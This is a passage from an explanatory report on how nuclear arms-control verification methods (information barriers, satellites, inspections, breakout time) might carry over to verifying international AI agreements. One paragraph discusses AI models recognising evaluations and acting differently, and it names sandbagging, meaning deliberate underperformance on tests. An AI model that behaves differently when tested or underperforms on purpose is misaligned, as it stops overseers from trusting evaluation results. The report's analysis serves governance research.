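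The study also relies on New START's procedures to cover deployed warheads, and those procedures have since lapsed. It was written mainly for Russia and the United States. The authors believe China's warheads move in a similar closed system, but they know far less about it.

### Information barriers

Another way to use a radiation detector on a secret object is with an information barrier, a sealed device that takes a detailed measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only the result, such as a green light if the object contains plutonium of the expected kind. The detailed reading stays inside the device because it might help a rival work out the object's design. Britain and Norway developed a prototype during a joint project on verifying disarmament.

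Both sides have to trust the box, but the host may suspect that it secretly stores the reading, and the inspector may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green. Designers have tried to address this by keeping the electronics simple and building the device jointly. They can also make several copies and let the inspectors use one chosen at random and take another apart. Even a device that works as intended may not detect a decoy that gives off the same radiation as a real warhead.

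Pomper and colleagues rate remote infrared cameras with information barriers as only somewhat intrusive, but they do not base their system on these cameras. The comparison between information barriers and the AI scheme described next is this reference's own, not Pan's or the Oxford report's.

### The counterpart for AI

A human inspector visiting a data centre would probably learn few secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that the inspector would mostly see the building, the hardware and the cables, which need to be checked anyway. An army might still object to revealing where its chips are. The more general problem is the number of chips. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.8 million data-centre chips in 2023, and an inspector who checked 200 of them every day would need more than 50 years to check them all. The inspector also couldn't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

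Their solution approximates what they call verifiable confidential computing. In its ideal form, a state could keep all its computations secret and still prove exactly what they were. The practical version would work like this:

- Inspectors from both sides check the hardware in the Prover's data centre. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering, and the two sides control every connection to the outside.
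- As the computers work, they or the network produce commitments to the code and data involved, which go to the Verifier.
- Later, the Prover sends the actual code and data in encrypted form to a second data centre on neutral territory, which both sides have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments.
- The Verifier supplies tests, some of which it keeps secret so that the Prover can't prepare for them. The neutral data centre runs them on the Prover's material and releases only the results.

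If a treaty banned training on certain biological data, for example, a test could search for such data without showing the Verifier anything else the Prover had trained on.

The design is much like the warhead study's, which also uses commitments and a joint data centre. Pan's name is on both, though that does not show that one influenced the other. The neutral data centre serves as the information barrier but is far more complicated than a detector with a green light.

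### Two ways to make the commitments

In the first version, the AI chips produce the commitments themselves. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip is using it and can prove to an outsider which code is running. Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key for this purpose. Harack and colleagues think governments could quickly apply this version to an important part of the world's AI compute because the feature already exists. Older chips without the feature would need another method, and any new on-chip features would take years to arrive.

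The main obstacle is trust in the chips. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key might be able to forge its reports, and the security of such keys is still in doubt. Even when a chip is working properly, rapid measurements of its power use can reveal some of the data it is processing. Fully examining an advanced chip destroys it. Inspectors can take apart one copy of an information barrier and trust the other copies to some extent, but there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

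The second version puts new devices on the data centre's network to make commitments to the traffic. They don't have to be as fast as AI chips, so the two countries could make them with older manufacturing methods, either together or in a form that each could examine. The first devices might be ready within months, though the time and cost of a full system are unknown. Chips that work closely together exchange too much data to record it all, so the devices would probably have to sit at the edges of groups of chips and would miss what happened inside. A Prover might also smuggle information past them by hiding it in digits that look like random noise.

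The two versions could run side by side, so that a cheat would have to defeat both, but both would still need a neutral data centre that can withstand the intelligence services of every country involved. Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre today that people believe could resist a serious attack by a capable state, and they expect reaching that standard to take years of intense work. They also estimate that full-scale verification could start only after one or more years of serious work on the whole system.

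Harack and colleagues note that development of the INF Treaty's monitoring equipment began years before the two governments signed it. Engineers could likewise start building and attacking prototypes of the network devices before any AI treaty exists.

### Secret tests and their side effects

Software can in principle reveal much less than a human inspector, who cannot forget what he has seen. But test results also reveal information, especially when there are many of them, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. A Verifier could, for example, write a test that fails whenever the Prover's code uses a certain method. The test would look like an ordinary compliance check, but its result would reveal a trade secret.

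The Prover could demand to read every test first, but then it could also prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest using further tests to check that a secret test does what the Verifier says it does, though they accept that this may never be perfect. Checking a warhead with a detector is easier, because the question is always the same and the warhead changes little.

Daley also worries about reports that look harmless. A series of them could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine this with satellite images and hiring data. A state that fears such inferences will provide less data. The other side will then be less certain and ask for more, and opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty as they did in the test-ban debate. Daley thinks it is still a matter of conjecture whether a system could prove compliance without revealing other secrets when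 the adversary is a state.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, a difficulty with no real nuclear equivalent. Models sometimes state during an evaluation that it may be a test. This does not show that they change their behaviour, and a model that always suspected a test would have no cue for when to switch. But if a model could tell tests from real use, a good result in the neutral data centre would be weak evidence of how it behaved elsewhere. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance on a test, among the open problems in evaluating models.

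How much this matters depends on what the agreement limits. A rule about how much compute or what kind of data is used in training does not depend on the model's behaviour, so the Verifier could check it from the records. For rules about behaviour, the neutral data centre could examine a random sample of what the model had actually done, as long as the commitments covered its ordinary use. The model might have taken those occasions for tests too, but it could not have predicted which ones the Verifier would pick.

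## Satellites, intelligence and the time needed to catch a violation

According to Harack and colleagues, every nuclear arms-control agreement before the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union depended on unilateral verification, in which a state uses its own satellites, sensors and spies and needs no help from the state it is watching. Arms-control treaties call the satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means".

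### What satellites could count

The early limits suited this method. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) but did not count warheads. Silos are hard to hide during construction. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, note that an American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide, so digging one leaves some 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside the hole. Missile submarines are built at a few well-known shipyards, and analysts can count them in port. Radio receivers picked up the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, and seismic stations recorded underground nuclear explosions.

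Jamming satellites or hiding silos under covers would have made this monitoring much less useful, so from 1972 treaties between the superpowers forbade interference with national technical means and deliberate concealment that would impede verification. In effect, each government agreed to let the other spy on it from space. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, the follow-on agreement of 1979, but both countries observed its limits until 1986 without any on-site inspections.

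Today private researchers can do some of the same work. In 2021, within about a month, they used commercial satellite images to find three Chinese silo fields with room for 320 silos. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, that was more than twice the number of silos Russia had in operation. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the discoveries. But a picture of a closed silo does not show whether it holds a missile.

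### Inspection by satellite

Morić and Korda want governments to help each other's satellites see more. They were writing shortly before New START expired, when Russia was refusing inspections. They proposed that the two countries keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and leave each other's satellites alone. The countries would then add what the study calls "cooperative technical means":

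- One side would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open the door while a satellite passed overhead. The same could be done with the hatches of a submarine in port.
- Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would count the bombers, and optical satellites would read the codes in clear weather.
- The host would uncover the front end of a chosen missile so that a satellite could count the objects that might be warheads. Alternatively, the two sides could agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number.

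The pictures would have to be very sharp. In one commercial image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the objects in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or protective water seals. American spy satellites can take sharper pictures. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts worked out from it that the satellites had a resolution of at least 10 centimetres.

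Pictures cannot distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit. This is only a small weakness, because a state trying to stay under a ceiling gains little by appearing to have extra warheads.

Morić and Korda cite a State Department assessment from January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START. The department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This is good evidence that remote monitoring can catch a large build-up, though American analysts presumably also relied on secret intelligence and on what they had learned from earlier inspections.

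The study suggests at one point that the scheme could match New START's transparency, but it also says that the chance of catching a violation would be lower at first. The second claim is more convincing, because a satellite cannot hold a radiation detector against a covered object. The scheme's main advantage is that governments that refuse inspectors might accept it. A government can also publish commercial images without revealing what its own spy satellites can see.

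### Pan on machine learning and open sources

Analysts have more images and records to search, and they increasingly use software for some of the searching. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from public information. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies says Pan's article "Next-Generation OSINT", in *The Nonproliferation Review*, examines how AI is transforming the open-source monitoring of nuclear and missile threats. The article is about using AI to monitor weapons programmes, which is a different problem from monitoring AI.

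*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes several examples of similar work. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has been developing tools to detect secret production of fissile material, illicit purchases and research that might help a weapons programme. Two American laboratories are building a model that looks for anomalies in data from reprocessing plants, where measurement error alone can hide a good deal of plutonium. The IAEA hopes that better algorithms will help it review footage from its cameras. The paper gives no error rates for these tools.

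The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) report *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes an older project, not Pan's, in which NTI and C4ADS, both American nonprofits, applied machine learning to trade records. In a baseline study of more than four million records, the software produced 50 new leads. Automated data preparation could also help analysts find twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual efforts had.

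With so many records, even a very accurate program can produce a lot of false leads. If it wrongly flagged one record in a thousand, four million records would yield about 4,000 false alarms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (2024) lists other weaknesses of AI in this field: the training data are often biased or incomplete, adversaries can hack the systems, and it is hard to understand how the systems reach their conclusions. An analyst might accept a tip from such a program as a reason to look further, but a government accusing another of breaking a treaty would need evidence that it could explain.

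### What AI looks like from outside

Large AI projects also leave physical traces. Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is, and a state can learn more from the centre's power supply and from chip purchases. Harack and colleagues think these traces make AI much easier to verify than cyberweapons, which a programmer might build on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware.

Smaller sites are harder to notice. A chip like Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips considered earlier would need about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use.

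Even a state that finds every data centre will not know which computations are running, because a building looks the same from above whatever its chips are doing. Harack and colleagues note that computing work is very difficult to classify reliably, even with substantial data on how the hardware is being used and no attempt to hide anything. An unusually large data centre would be a warning if developers had to train a large model in one place, but the Oxford report assumes they can scatter the training, which would remove that signal.

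Spies and hackers may learn what is happening inside a facility, but a treaty can't count on them. They may lose access when the other side improves its security, and one country may see far more than its rival does. Governments also face what political scientists call the disclosure dilemma. Revealing a violation may also reveal how they found out about it, so they may prefer to keep quiet.

Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that unilateral monitoring cannot by itself verify rules on AI development. It can still make lying riskier, because a state that declares five data centres when it has six must worry that a rival has photographed the sixth, traced its chips or recruited one of its engineers. The SALT negotiators could choose limits that satellites could check. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number and size of data centres, but those limits would not restrict what each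 side ran inside them.

Pan and Cheng consider a terrorist group running a downloaded model on its own hardware, which would be almost invisible from outside. They argue that governance modelled on arms verification or safeguards is "no longer sufficient" for the risk that such groups will use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. They suggest taxing AI products according to how dangerous they are and giving companies credit for work against proliferation. Their argument does not contradict the Oxford report, which deals with agreements between states, but it shows that Pan sees limits to extending the nuclear model.

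### The Uppsala data and a network for monitoring AI

An international body could collect some of these outside signs for all members of a treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for precedents in an Uppsala University database that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the treaty's parties. The IAEA, for example, uses permanent cameras and seals, and the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a monitoring system of 337 facilities. By contrast, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties.

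*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database but counts 31 agreements in it. It found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors. Institutions were responsible for 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, in which the verifier asks to see a particular site.

These figures describe what treaties have provided for and do not show that remote monitoring works better. Only 21 of the 99 mechanisms were institutional, so a few entries could change the ratio considerably. The superpowers also had their own satellites, so they had less need to write other forms of remote monitoring into their treaties.

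Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would continuously gather data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because under past treaties states have tended not to demand one when a great power backed the suspect.

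Like a satellite, the network could miss a data centre's switch from permitted to forbidden work, because the centre might use as much power as before. A state could also falsify the figures for its own grid. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see further difficulties. Inspection procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for an international inspector.

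### Breakout time

How often a Verifier must check depends on how quickly a state could do something dangerous. Crews need about 12 hours to load a large Russian missile into its silo, so a satellite that passes once a day could miss the whole operation. For a nuclear programme, the equivalent is breakout time, which is how long a state would need to go from compliance to a bomb. The IAEA uses similar reasoning in its inspection goals, which require faster detection for plutonium metal than for spent fuel.

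Detecting a violation before the breakout is complete is not enough if there is no time left to act. In simplified form, the requirement is:

time between checks + time to confirm a violation + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a bomb, inspectors need one month to confirm their suspicions and other governments need six months to respond. Inspectors must check at least every five months. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching a violation, they need four checks in those five months for a 94% chance of catching it. If the state needs only six months to build a bomb, no schedule of checks is frequent enough, because confirming and responding take seven.

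The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, known as the JCPOA, was designed to keep Iran's breakout time at around a year. Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the Oxford report, considered the AI equivalent of breakout time in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, while Israel was bombing Iran in June 2025. He argues that some "very specific but important change" might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. He calls this plausible but not self-evident, and adds that the most dangerous activities may turn out to take months or more.

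How long a violation takes depends largely on what the agreement forbids. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. A state with a million such chips in declared data centres could do it in about three days if it broke the rules and used them all as efficiently. Switching off a safety feature in a model it had already trained might take only seconds. A state with idle or reassignable chips has already done the slow work of acquiring them, whereas Iran had to spend time enriching uranium.

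Continuous monitoring is one possible reply. The network devices that Harack and colleagues propose would record a data centre's traffic continuously, but the neutral data centre would examine the records later, and some states may insist on a delay to protect their secrets. A violator would know that the violation would probably be discovered eventually, but might not care if it needed only three days.

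Brundage suggests that AI systems could serve as auditors and would become more capable as the systems they audited became more dangerous. This could greatly shorten the time needed to notice and confirm a violation. But both governments would have to trust the auditor, and Brundage does not think anyone knows which risks it could handle. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automated checks would be enough or people would have to judge the ambiguous cases. If people had to judge them, confirmation could again take days.

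Monitoring and auditing speed up detection without changing the breakout time. Rules that apply earlier in development can lengthen it. Harack and colleagues prefer to control the supply of chips and which models developers may create, instead of how people use finished models, much as a treaty might control coal and steel instead of tanks. They argue that such agreements are more robust and that nobody yet knows how powerful AI will be. Such controls also allow more time to catch a violation, because a state that first had to build a large data centre would need many months, and satellites could observe the construction. However, limits on chips also restrict harmless uses, and improving algorithms would steadily reduce the extra time.

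### Detection and enforcement

Harack and colleagues treat detection and enforcement as separate requirements and concentrate on detection. They use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain why both matter. Suppose that each month cooperation is worth 3 points to each side, cheating an honest partner is worth 5, and mutual cheating is worth 1. Each side values next month's points at 95% of this month's. If the victim responds to cheating by ending cooperation for good, a cheat does better than an honest player only if the cheating goes undetected for at least 14 months. Faster detection therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only if the victim responds.

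The calculation also holds only if the victim can still respond. If a few days of cheating gave one side a decisive military advantage, the other might be unable to punish it later, and the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. Nobody knows whether AI could provide such an advantage, but a government that thought it could would want far more certainty than the SALT treaties offered.

Iran shows that detection may settle little. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran's programme, but the country was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and a decision is much harder to inspect than a uranium plant. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects something similar with AI. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and still not know whether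 a company had disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its research.

Brundage also thinks the crisis plausibly would not have happened if the JCPOA had still been in place. The United States had left it in 2018, and the IAEA had no power to restore the agreement. An IAEA for AI would have no more power over a state that refused to follow the rules. If a breakout could take days, governments would have little time to negotiate a response after an alarm, so they would need to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to act on, which data centres would shut down and who could give the order.
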